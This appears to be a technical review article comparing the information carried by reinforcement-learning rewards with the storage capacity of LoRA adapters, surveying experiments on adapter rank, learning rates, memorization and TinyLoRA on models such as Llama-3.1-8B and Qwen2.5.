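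The frozen network's knowledge doesn't increase how much random data an adapter can store. When the team attached a rank-16 adapter to a network with random weights, it stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, against 2.80 on the pretrained model. But the random network's output scores were so small that no adapter could make any token more than about 2% likely. Once the team added a single trained number that multiplied the scores, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random network and 2.96 on the pretrained model.

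### Comparing the rewards with the room

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| MATH run, one bit per attempt | 320,000 |
| MATH run, if each problem has one accepted answer | 50,000 |
| R1-Zero, one bit per attempt | 5.3 million |
| Rank-1 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits per parameter | 5.2 million |
| Rank-16 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits per parameter | 84 million |

At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-1 adapter can hold sixteen times as many bits as the MATH run could store. The maximum for R1-Zero is just above the capacity of the rank-1 adapter in the table, but a rank-2 adapter on Llama-3.1-8B would be enough. DeepSeek also used a far larger model, whose rank-1 adapter would be larger too.

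Supervised training needs far more adapter parameters than reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* recommends, as a very rough rule, at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the example answers. If the MATH run had used 320,000 worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each, it would have needed at least 320 million parameters under this rule, or a rank of about 122 on Llama-3.1-8B.

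The margin of sixteen is less safe than it looks, for two reasons. First, capacity is what an adapter holds after very long training on the same data, and a short run uses less of it. After 2,000 steps, the rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B had stored only about half of what it held after 16,000. Second, noise from the randomly sampled answers also takes up capacity. In supervised training, Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven out of eight training tokens were junk, models trained with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without junk. The loss should be smaller with policy gradients, because advantages can be positive or negative and much of the noise cancels.

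### The same adapter under two kinds of training

Tan and colleagues trained the same rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with SFT and with GRPO. The adapter had 2.2 million parameters, so at 2 bits per parameter it could hold more than 4 million bits. Both methods made three passes over the same 2,000 problems. GRPO sampled eight answers per problem and gave a reward of 1 if the first line began with the right answer.

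The first task was adding three-digit numbers. Before fine-tuning, the model got 77% of unseen sums right. SFT raised this to between 93.5% and 96%, and GRPO raised it to 94%, so any difference in storage can't be because one method learned the task much better.

An adapter that has learned to add predicts all sums better, including sums it has never seen, so random text would not have worked as a test here. The team instead measured how many bits the adapter saved on its 2,000 training answers and subtracted what it saved on 2,000 unseen ones. The difference was 215 bits for SFT and 113 for GRPO. Some of that difference could arise because one set of sums happened to be easier than the other. To correct for this, the team trained control adapters on 2,000 other sums and scored them on the same two sets, which gave differences of 22 bits for SFT and 55 for GRPO. Subtracting these leaves about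 193 bits specific to the training examples for SFT and about 57 for GRPO. The resulting factor of three is rough, because there were three runs per method and the SFT controls had a standard deviation of 36 bits.

GRPO sampled 48,000 answers, so the rewards could have carried up to 48,000 bits. The 57 stored bits are about 0.1% of that. The limit is lower when the pass rate is taken into account, because a reward has an entropy of 0.78 bits at a pass rate of 77% and 0.33 bits at 94%. Even at 0.33 bits per reward, the limit is more than 15,000 bits.

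The 48,000 bits cover everything the rewards could reveal, including how to lay out an answer and avoid common mistakes. The 57 bits leave out whatever also helps with unseen sums, which is what people train a model for. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that GRPO wasted 99.9% of its information.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, come closer to measuring the useful part. They trained an adapter with reinforcement learning, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it, with the first model scoring every token. The smaller adapter used TinyLoRA, a variant of LoRA that can have as few as one trained parameter, and they rounded its parameters to a few levels. On average it was 14,796 times more compressible than the original adapter, and it kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy across mathematics,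 programming, general knowledge and database queries.

The team wanted small updates because a short description has no space for thousands of memorized answers. If an update compresses to $C$ bits and training used $m$ problems, their theorem says that, with high probability, accuracy on new problems is lower than on the training problems by at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2}{2m}}$$

leaving out smaller terms. For 10,000 problems and a 300-bit update, this is about 10 percentage points. The experiment shows that a very short description of the improvement exists. It does not show that one-bit rewards are enough to find it, since the small adapter learned from a teacher's grade on every token. When the team trained TinyLoRA directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, it earned lower rewards in the same number of steps.

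### Why GRPO stored anything about its examples

GRPO can store an answer even when the reward only marks it right or wrong. Tan and colleagues explain this by saying that "a rewarded sample carries the full answer". The model wrote the digits itself, and the reward only marks them as correct. On the addition task most samples were already correct, so GRPO reinforced each training answer many times. The one-bit limit restricts what GRPO can learn about answers the model does not produce, but GRPO can still store answers the model produces often.

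The two ways of counting agree for short answers. Suppose the model gives the right sum with probability $p$ and the verifier accepts nothing else. The answer's codelength is $-\log_2 p$ bits, and a success carries the same number of bits. If training then makes the model give this answer every time, the codelength falls by that amount, to zero. For an answer that starts with a probability of three quarters, the codelength can fall by only 0.42 bits, which helps explain why GRPO's 57 bits come to just 0.03 per example.

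### Planted secrets

The second task tested answers that the model would rarely produce. Ordinary questions gave a fictional employee's record and asked for one field of it, so the model could read the answer from the record. Among these, the team planted questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", which came with no record and had a secret random number as the answer. Only an adapter that had stored the number could answer correctly. Eighteen of these secrets were two-digit codes containing 6.6 bits each, and 36 were eight-digit identifiers containing 26.4 bits each.

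Both methods reached 100% on ordinary unseen questions. SFT also stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes and 60% of those in the identifiers. When an identifier was planted once in the training data, and so seen once in each of the three passes, the adapter stored 4.5 of its 26.4 bits. It stored 18.9 bits with four copies and 23.8 with sixteen.

GRPO stored none of either kind. For the identifiers, this was nearly certain from the start. The model had 384 attempts at an identifier with sixteen copies, and even if it had guessed only among the 90 million possible identifiers, its chance of hitting the right one would have been about one in 230,000. It never did, so all of those rewards were 0.

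The two-digit codes are more interesting because the model did sometimes guess them. Before training, their average codelength was 9.1 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 550. A code with 64 copies received 1,536 attempts, so about three correct guesses would be expected, and the actual number ranged from zero to ten. GRPO lowered the average codelength of these codes only from 9.1 to 8.9 bits, and by 0.48 bits for the code guessed correctly ten times. The test counts a secret as partly stored only when its codelength falls below 6.6 bits, so the measured storage was zero.

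Tan and colleagues think the one-bit argument applies to the secrets, since an answer the model rarely samples earns few rewards. That is right for the identifiers. But for any code the model guessed even once, the rewards contained the whole secret, and GRPO still failed to learn it. Small steps are a likely cause, because the learning rate was a tenth of that used for SFT and a penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

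These comparisons come from one half-billion-parameter model, one adapter configuration and two synthetic tasks with very short answers. The team notes that GRPO might store more with other rewards, longer training or tasks where the model often samples the relevant content.

### Storing the model's own text

With long answers, the amount of information stored in the weights no longer matches the amount in the reward. The update raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, so the weights can store much text that the verifier never checked.

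Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found that models also memorize false statements from the attempts that training rewards. They trained six open models of up to 30 billion parameters with GRPO on factual questions and collected false claims from the reasoning in correctly answered attempts. For example, a model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, take it back, and still name the right mountain at the end. They turned each false claim into a multiple-choice question and tested the model on it before and after the update. The models chose the false claim 4.83 percentage points more often after training had rewarded an attempt containing it, compared with a rise of 0.17 points for false claims about questions outside the training set. They memorized retracted claims about as strongly as the others.

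Reinforcement learning also seems to store some of the training questions. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) gave only the opening of the chat format to Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, and the model wrote out some of its training questions word for word. The probability of some questions had risen from $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$, which shortens their codelength by about 20 bits. However, *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, cites earlier work on learning from human feedback that found minimal evidence of memorized reinforcement-learning data.

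This is odd, because PPO raises the probability of the model's answers and has no term for the questions. The paper does not establish the mechanism. Part of the rise may come from the model learning what kind of question usually follows the chat format. Separating that from storage would require a comparison with similar questions the model had never seen, like the one Tan and colleagues used.

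## Do experiments bear out the prediction about rank?

The bit count leads to three predictions about adapters. In reinforcement learning, a rank-1 adapter should do as well as full fine-tuning, because even rank 1 can hold all the information in the rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an adapter should do worse than full fine-tuning once the example answers contain more information than it can hold. Training that grades every step or token should require a higher rank than training that grades only the final answer.

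Thinking Machines tested the predictions for reinforcement learning and SFT on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, comparing full fine-tuning with adapters of rank 1 to 512.

### Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each update. The model learns too little if the rate is too low and is damaged if it is too high, so LoRA and full fine-tuning can be compared fairly only when each has a rate that suits it. Thinking Machines tried a range of rates for every LoRA rank and for full fine-tuning, and compared the best runs.

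LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. A fit to 14 Llama and Qwen models put the factor at 9.8. The team has no good theory of why, and its derivation gives a different factor, the model's width divided by 2α, which is 4,096 / 64 = 64 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The rank hardly affects the best learning rate. The product $BA$ is a sum of $r$ rank-1 matrices, and LoRA divides that sum by $r$. The first update changes each of these matrices by the same amount on average, so the adapter also changes by that amount at any rank. The early learning curves were so alike across ranks that the team worried a bug was making the code ignore the rank. In longer runs, the best learning rate was a little lower at rank 1 and varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

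### When an adapter runs out of room

For SFT, the team made one pass over Tulu3, a set of instruction-following examples, and over part of OpenThoughts3, which contains worked reasoning. High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same loss curve, with the loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first, but then their loss fell more slowly, starting with the lowest ranks.

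If storage is limited, an adapter should keep up at first and then fall behind at a point that depends on its rank, as it does here. Thinking Machines report only that this point correlates with rank, whereas the bit count implies that doubling the rank should roughly double the amount of text an adapter can take in before it falls behind.

A similar gap appears in test scores. *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article by Kevin Lu, reports that full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger model's answers to 400,000 problems gave a score of 60% on AIME 2024, and that a rank-32 adapter trailed by 13%. Such an adapter has about 87 million parameters, which can store about 174 million bits at 2 bits each. The answers would contain 400 million bits if they averaged only 1,000 tokens, at about 1 bit per token.

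The run on 400,000 problems used large batches (a batch is the set of examples averaged into one update), which may account for some of that 13%. On a 10,000-example subset of OpenThoughts3, Thinking Machines found that larger batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank did not help, so the adapters did not lack capacity. The likely reason is that training a product of two matrices works less well with large batches than training one matrix directly.

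### Attention-only adapters

Many early users of LoRA adapted only the attention matrices, as Hu and colleagues had recommended. Thinking Machines compared this with adapting only the MLP matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. The attention adapter had rank 256 and 250 million parameters, while the MLP adapter had rank 128 and 240 million parameters. The MLP adapter learned much better despite being slightly smaller, and adapting both kinds of matrix was no better than adapting the MLP matrices alone. The same happened on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative MLPs and sends each token through eight of them.

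Attention-only adapters also did worse in reinforcement learning on MATH, where capacity should not matter according to the bit count. Even at rank 1, an attention-only adapter on Llama-3.1-8B has 852,000 parameters. Tan and colleagues measured 0.53 bits per parameter for attention adapters on a much smaller model. At that rate, the rank-1 adapter could hold about 450,000 bits, more than the 320,000 that the rewards could supply. The placement of the parameters therefore matters independently of their number.

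Thinking Machines suggest an explanation based on gradients. Training on one token changes the prediction of another to the extent that their gradients point the same way, and the layers with the most parameters, which in these models are the MLPs, contribute most to this overlap. An adapter that covers the MLPs therefore generalizes from one token to another much like full fine-tuning, at least early in training, while one that leaves them out does not.

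### Rank 1 in reinforcement learning

The main reinforcement-learning experiments used the Llama-3.1-8B base model on GSM8K and MATH. The team avoided Qwen models because their developers had already trained them on data that improves mathematical ability, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. Adapters of every rank, including rank 1, appeared to reach the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, though the results were noisy. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates than full fine-tuning.

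A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DeepMath, which has about 103,000 mostly harder problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. At the best learning rate for each setting, LoRA at different ranks and full fine-tuning had nearly the same curves and nearly the same scores on AIME 2024 and 2025. With both methods, the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and backtrack from mistakes.

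The match has also been seen with rewards that aren't verifiable. Li and colleagues cite a study in which LoRA equalled or slightly beat full fine-tuning when LLaMA-7B was trained with PPO on human preferences. In that study too, each answer received a single score.

### Experiments in which rank 1 fell short

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, that RLVR needs a minimum of trainable capacity. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from R1's written reasoning, and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. Full fine-tuning reached 44.9%, a rank-32 adapter 42.5%, and a rank-1 adapter 40.5%, the same as the model's score before training.

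Their run was short enough that a rank-1 adapter should have had the capacity. Training took 1,024 steps with a batch size of 128, which makes 131,000 rewards if the batch size counts answers and about a million if it counts problems with eight answers each. Going by the size of the rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter on the same matrices would have around 700,000 parameters and hold about 1.4 million bits. (The paper puts the rank-1 adapter at 0.0015% of the model, a thirty-second of what this scaling gives. Either that figure is a slip or the adapter covered only a few of the matrices.)

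The learning rate is a more likely cause. The main comparison used the same rate for every method, and a separate test tried lower rates but no higher ones, so neither tested LoRA with its tenfold increase. The result for LoRA+ suggests that a higher rate would have helped. LoRA+ trains the same two matrices at the same rank but uses a higher learning rate for $B$, and it scored 43.9%, more than half of the way from ordinary LoRA to full fine-tuning.

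A difference of two percentage points is also small in this experiment. A rank-32 adapter trained with plain GRPO instead of DAPO scored 40.5% as well, and Yin and colleagues regard the differences between algorithms as insignificant. Some other changes had much larger effects, even with the rank still at 32. DoRA, which trains the size and direction of the weights separately, reached 46.6%, above full fine-tuning. PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the strongest components of the original matrix, ended at 0.2%. Limited adapter capacity might explain a score of 40.5%, but it is unlikely to explain a fall to 0.2%.

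Yin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, where LoRA scored 54.8% and DoRA 55.0%. They did not report results for full fine-tuning or rank 1 at that size.

Low ranks also did worse in two of the three experiments in *RL Learning with LoRA*, by the developer kalomaze. The exception was the first, in which a rank-1 adapter on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to keep a growing list of names in alphabetical order almost as well as full fine-tuning did. When the same model had to put shuffled sentences back in order, ranks 1 and 4 were clearly behind ranks 16 and 64 after 100 steps. On mathematics with long answers, a 7-billion-parameter model learned more slowly with each reduction in rank.

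These runs divided the adapter's output by $\sqrt{r}$ instead of $r$ to keep the gradients equally large at all ranks. But Adam, the usual optimizer, takes steps of about the same size however large the gradients are. With Adam, the first update would change the model's weights about eight times as much at rank 64 as at rank 1. The low ranks may therefore have been learning too slowly, and kalomaze notes that the reward at rank 1 was still changing when the run ended. The shape of the curves also suggests this, because in SFT the adapters that ran out of capacity started out level with the others.

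### Experiments in which high rank failed

In *Plasticity vs. Rigidity*, an EACL student workshop paper, Khan, Tafveez and Bhatti (2026) trained five models of up to 1.5 billion parameters at ranks 8, 64 and 256. Each run used a single GPU for at most 24 hours. Two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and DeepScaleR-1.5B, improved most at rank 256. DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. The performance of two others, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen3-0.6B, collapsed at rank 256 on a standard set of MATH problems but was roughly unchanged at lower ranks.

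A lack of capacity seems unlikely to have limited performance at rank 8. One pass over the 7,000 training problems, with eight attempts at each, gives 56,000 rewards. Each reward combined a mark for correctness with one for format, so together they carry at most 112,000 bits, whereas a rank-8 adapter on a model of this size has several million parameters. Khan and colleagues used one learning rate throughout, ran each setting once, and had too little memory for full fine-tuning. They say a lower learning rate might have prevented the collapses.

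The sharpest collapse is in *Structure Over Scale*, in which Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on the 5,399 hardest problems in DeepMath. The table shows their results beside those for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. The columns use different tests, so only the trend within each column is meaningful.

| Trained part | Yin and colleagues, 1.5B model | Kazakov and Javat, 8B model |
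|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 40.5% | 79.3% |
| Rank 4 | not tested | 79.3% |
| Rank 8 | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Rank 16 | 43.9% | 76.2% |
| Rank 32 | 42.5% | 77.3% |
| Rank 64 | not tested | 73.1% |
| Rank 128 | not tested | 4.7% |
| Rank 256 | not tested | 2.3% |
| Whole model | 44.9% | 77.3% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, rank 1 did as well as anything else. Its two-point lead over full fine-tuning is too small to be meaningful, because full fine-tuning's scores had a standard deviation of more than seven points across random seeds.

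A rank-128 adapter can represent every update that a rank-1 adapter can, so its failure must come from the training. Thinking Machines trained the same base model at rank 128 without trouble, after choosing the learning rate for each rank. Kazakov and Javat used one rate for all ranks and made a single pass over the problems. Batch size also mattered. Rank 64 scored 73% and 74% in two runs with 64 answers per batch, but below 9% in two runs with 128, which also halves the number of updates.

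Kazakov and Javat also ran one of the few tests outside mathematics, on a set of logic puzzles called Enigmata. A rank-8 LoRA adapter solved 11.8% of the puzzles and the fully fine-tuned model 19.1%, with one run of each. QuanTA, an adapter of a different design, solved 20.6% with only 35 million trained parameters, so a small number of parameters was evidently enough for the puzzles. It is impossible to tell from these runs whether the low rank or an unsuitable learning rate held LoRA back.

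### How far the model drifts

In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why small adapters work that doesn't involve bits. Their paper, from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories and the Swiss university EPFL, measures how far training moves a model from its starting point. They use the *KL divergence*, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_0)$ over text that the trained model writes, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

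The team trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on GSM8K for 300 steps, at ranks from 4 to 128. The divergence rose steadily with rank and was about ten times as large at ranks of 64 and above as at ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy barely changed, so most of the extra divergence at high rank did nothing useful. Without a drift penalty, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 76.0% on GSM8K at rank 4 and 77.6% at rank 128, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 68.2% and 68.0% at the same ranks.

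A higher rank can do harm. On Gemma-3-1B, full fine-tuning earned a reward of 3.0 with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model and fell to zero without it, whereas a rank-16 adapter earned just under 4.0 either way. The low rank seems to keep the model close to where it began, as the penalty does. Rottman and colleagues also prove that, for a network with a single layer, the divergence from the starting model cannot exceed a bound that grows with rank. But for a layer 4,096 wide, the factor that contains the rank rises by only 30% between ranks 4 and 128, so the theorem alone doesn't explain a tenfold increase in divergence. All the experiments used one learning rate and one random seed.

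If this is right, a rank-1 adapter could match or beat full fine-tuning even if rewards carried many more bits than they do, because it is harder to break a model with a rank-1 adapter.

### Grading every step or every token

Another way to test the prediction is to use a denser signal, which changes the number of bits per episode while keeping the model and the problems the same. Process supervision marks each step right or wrong, so it can supply up to one bit per step instead of one per answer.

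On-policy distillation grades every token. The model in training, the *student*, writes an answer just as it would in reinforcement learning. A stronger model, the *teacher*, then reads the answer and computes how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

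Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.3 and the update makes the token less likely. If the teacher gives it 0.9, the reward is +0.59. Training then uses policy gradient with $r_t$ as the advantage of token $t$. *RLCSD* (2026) describes this as REINFORCE with a separate reward for each token.

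In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student had to say how many ice cubes were in a frying pan. The right answer was zero, because ice melts, but the student treated the question as arithmetic. The teacher graded the tokens that began this line of thought lowest. The wrong final number got almost no penalty, since it followed from the earlier tokens. A verifier would have given the whole answer a 0.

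Like *SRPO*, the article treats the information as proportional to the answer's length, but this doesn't mean that every token supplies a bit. The teacher grades only the token the student sampled, so the grade is a noisy estimate of how the two models differ at that point. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) reports that training on more of the tokens is not always better.

To compare the two signals directly, Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on DeepMath with a rank-128 adapter. It then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model, also with a rank-128 adapter. The copy reached the teacher's level in under 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning. Training on a single problem for 20 steps, with 256 attempts per step, was enough to come close to the teacher's performance on AIME 2024.

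The speed-up fits the claim that token-level grades carry more information per episode, but it is little evidence about rank, since both runs used rank 128. The prediction also has a gap, because a denser signal calls for more rank only if the model learns more from it. Here the student ended up behaving almost exactly like its teacher, so its adapter should need about as much capacity as the teacher's, even if the grades contained a thousand times as many bits as the rewards. Zhu, Alur and Kang's experiment, in which an adapter thousands of times more compressible learned from token-level grades, is consistent with this.

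The rank-32 adapter trailed full fine-tuning by 13% after SFT but by only 6% after on-policy distillation. Distillation started from the SFT models, so part of the 6% gap may be left over from SFT.

### A student project on reward density

The most direct test is Gernitis's *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a 2026 student project for a Stanford course. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with a reward for the final answer, for each step, or for each token. The rest of the training was the same, except that LoRA and full fine-tuning had separate learning rates. Gernitis tested each reward with five LoRA ranks and with full fine-tuning, using three random seeds per setting, for a total of 54 runs. Before training, the model solved 37.5% of the test problems.

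| Trained part | Final answer | Each step (best score) | Each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 42.7% |
| Rank 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 40.7% |
| Rank 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% | 45.0% |
| Rank 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Rank 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% | 43.0% |
| Whole model | 55.3% | 48.3% | 42.0% |

Rank 1 came close to full fine-tuning under all three signals, with no sign that the denser signals needed a higher rank. Gernitis concludes that the capacity hypothesis is false and that the limit comes from training dynamics.

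The step rewards caused trouble at every rank. Each token's advantage was the sum of the rewards for all later steps, so answers with many steps produced updates up to about nine times the normal size. The model learned to write more and more steps until it hit the length limit without giving an answer, and its accuracy fell to zero. The table shows the best scores before that happened. Training with token-level grading stayed stable because each token kept its own reward.

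The strength of the evidence against the prediction depends on whether training supplied enough information to fill a rank-1 adapter. Each run had 100 steps of 16 answers, so the final-answer rewards carried at most 1,600 bits. The teacher graded between 1.3 and 2.5 million tokens, at roughly 800 to 1,536 tokens per answer. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 1.1 million parameters and could hold about 2.2 million bits. The teacher's grades could have filled it only if nearly every token had supplied a full bit of new information, but a student and a teacher from the same family agree on most tokens. By the bit count's arithmetic, rank 1 should therefore have been enough in all three cases.

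The test set also had only 100 problems. At that size, chance alone moves a score by about five points, and token-level grading had raised accuracy by only about that much. A real difference between ranks could easily have gone unnoticed.

*When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) compares the sizes of the reward and distillation gradients. Their ratio varied by only about 9% across ranks 8 to 64, so a low rank doesn't seem to weaken one signal more than the other. But the size of a gradient doesn't measure how much information it carries, and the experiment did not include a search for the rank at which either kind of training fails.

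### Too much room at rank 1

Experiments that tuned the learning rate separately for each method support the prediction that rank 1 is enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics. They are much weaker evidence for the proposed explanation, that rank 1 is enough because each episode provides so little information. Even at rank 1, the adapter in Thinking Machines' MATH run had about sixteen times the capacity needed to store all the information the rewards could provide, or over a hundred times if each problem has only one acceptable answer.

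Rank 1 would therefore have been enough even if every reward had carried ten bits. It would also have been enough if the number of bits were irrelevant and the model needed only a slight adjustment to use what it already knew.

To show that the number of bits determines how large an adapter must be, researchers would have to shrink the adapter until training fails, then check whether training on more episodes requires a larger one. At 2 bits per parameter, 320,000 bits fill 160,000 parameters, about as many as a rank-1 adapter has on two of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 blocks. Researchers have since trained adapters with far fewer parameters.

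## How can thirteen trained parameters be enough?

Even at rank 1, a LoRA adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model has about 2.5 million trained numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, found a way to go much lower. With their method, TinyLoRA, thirteen trained numbers raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the thirteen numbers take up 26 bytes. (John Morris, the first author, also led the random-token measurements of how much a model can memorize.)

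### Shrinking the adapter

TinyLoRA starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces and orders them by strength. Each piece responds to one direction of the input and adds a multiple of one direction to the output. Keeping only the $r$ strongest pieces gives an approximation:

$$W \approx U \Sigma V^\top$$

The $r$ columns of $V$ are the input directions, the $r$ columns of $U$ are the output directions, and $\Sigma$ has the strengths on its diagonal.

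Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-XS*, froze these directions and trained only a small square matrix $R$ between them:

$$W' = W + U \Sigma R V^\top$$

$R$ has $r^2$ entries, however large $W$ is. A diagonal entry strengthens or weakens an existing piece, while an off-diagonal entry connects the input direction of one piece to the output direction of another. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 blocks with seven matrices each, so LoRA-XS trains 784 numbers at rank 2 and 196 at rank 1.

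TinyLoRA replaces $R$ with a weighted sum of random matrices:

$$R = c_1 P_1 + c_2 P_2 + \dots + c_k P_k$$

The program draws the matrices $P_i$ once, before training, and then leaves them alone. Training adjusts only the coefficients $c_i$. Suppose that the two strongest pieces of a matrix have strengths 50 and 30, and that there is a single coefficient $c$, with

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -1.2 \\ 0.3 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

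Setting $c$ to 0.01 raises the strengths to 50.3 and 30.24. It also connects the second input direction to the first output direction with a strength of −0.6, and the first input direction to the second output direction with a strength of 0.09. Doubling $c$ doubles all four changes. Changing $c$ can therefore only move the matrix along one line, which the random draw determines.

The last step is to let several matrices share coefficients. If every 16 matrices share one coefficient, the 196 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B form thirteen groups (the last one is smaller), which is probably where the thirteen parameters come from. If all 196 matrices share one coefficient, the adapter has a single trained parameter.

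| Trained part of Qwen2.5-7B | Trained parameters |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 2 | 784 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, one coefficient for every 16 matrices | 13 |
| TinyLoRA, one coefficient for all matrices | 1 |

Morris and colleagues kept the two strongest pieces of each matrix. Keeping more made the results worse, perhaps because a few coefficients are harder to train when each one changes more things at once. Sharing coefficients between neighbouring matrices worked better than sharing them between matrices of the same type. For a fixed number of parameters, giving each matrix fewer coefficients also worked better than making more matrices share them.

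### Rewards against worked examples

For the GSM8K experiment, the team ran GRPO for three passes over about 7,500 training problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass. The reward was 1 for an exact match with the correct answer. For each adapter size, they tried seven learning rates and used the best, averaging over three random seeds. This avoids the problem with the rank comparisons that used one learning rate throughout.

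| Trained parameters | GRPO | SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Training a single parameter with GRPO added about four points. SFT needed at least a million parameters to work well.

At each size, the adapter could express the same updates under SFT and GRPO, so SFT could in principle have reached the settings that GRPO found. Morris and colleagues think it didn't because an example answer has no label showing which of its features matter. SFT trains the model to match every token, so the few trained parameters have to fit the wording as well as the mathematics. GRPO compares answers with different rewards, and features unrelated to the reward tend to cancel out. The example answers also came from outside the model, and the team notes that SFT on the model's own answers might give different results.

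The paper describes reinforcement learning as offering "less information" than SFT but making "more information-dense updates", which sounds contradictory. The first phrase refers to how much the training data could teach, which for a reward is at most one bit per episode. The second seems to mean that each trained parameter improves accuracy more. A sparse signal with little noise could well have that effect, but accuracy per parameter does not measure information in bits.

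### 90,000 bits of reward and 208 bits of adapter

The GRPO run included 7,500 × 4 × 3 = 90,000 attempts, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits. The adapter's thirteen parameters are 16-bit numbers, so it can hold at most 208 bits about the verifier or anything else, however it was trained.

A stricter count of the rewards hardly changes the comparison. If each problem has one acceptable answer, twelve attempts at it carry at most $\log_2 13$, or 3.7 bits. That makes about 28,000 bits for the whole training set, still more than 130 times what the adapter can hold.

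The improvement to 91% therefore took at most 208 bits, far below the limit set by the rewards. Thinking Machines argued that a small adapter is enough because it can store all the information the rewards could provide. This adapter could store only about 0.2% of that information and still worked. Counting bits gives an adapter size that should be sufficient, but it doesn't explain why an adapter hundreds of times smaller also works.

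For scale, the instruction "Let's think step by step." takes up 25 bytes as plain text.

With so few parameters, numerical precision seems to matter more than it did in the random-token experiments. When Morris and colleagues compared TinyLoRA adapters of equal size in bytes, the 32-bit adapters did better than the 16-bit ones, despite having half as many parameters. Lower precision may round away the small updates made during training.

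### Harder problems, larger models and Llama

The team also trained on 8,523 harder problems, mostly following the settings of the earlier SimpleRL project. With eight attempts per problem and three passes through the set, the rewards could carry up to about 205,000 bits. The table shows accuracy in percent for the model that Morris and colleagues label Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Trained parameters | Average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math |
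|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3 | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 25.7 |
| 13 | 50.1 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 16.0 | 36.3 | 27.1 |
| 49 | 49.6 | 91.5 | 74.2 | 55.5 | 12.6 | 37.2 | 26.6 |
| 196 | 53.2 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 92.2 | 77.0 | 65.0 | 16.7 | 40.1 | 35.7 |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 91.9 | 78.0 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 41.0 | 37.5 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 43.3 | 37.1 |
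| 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 40.4 | 38.6 |

Taken at face value, the results show that training 13 parameters gave two thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 16 parameters gave only 29% of the improvement and 252 gave 80%.

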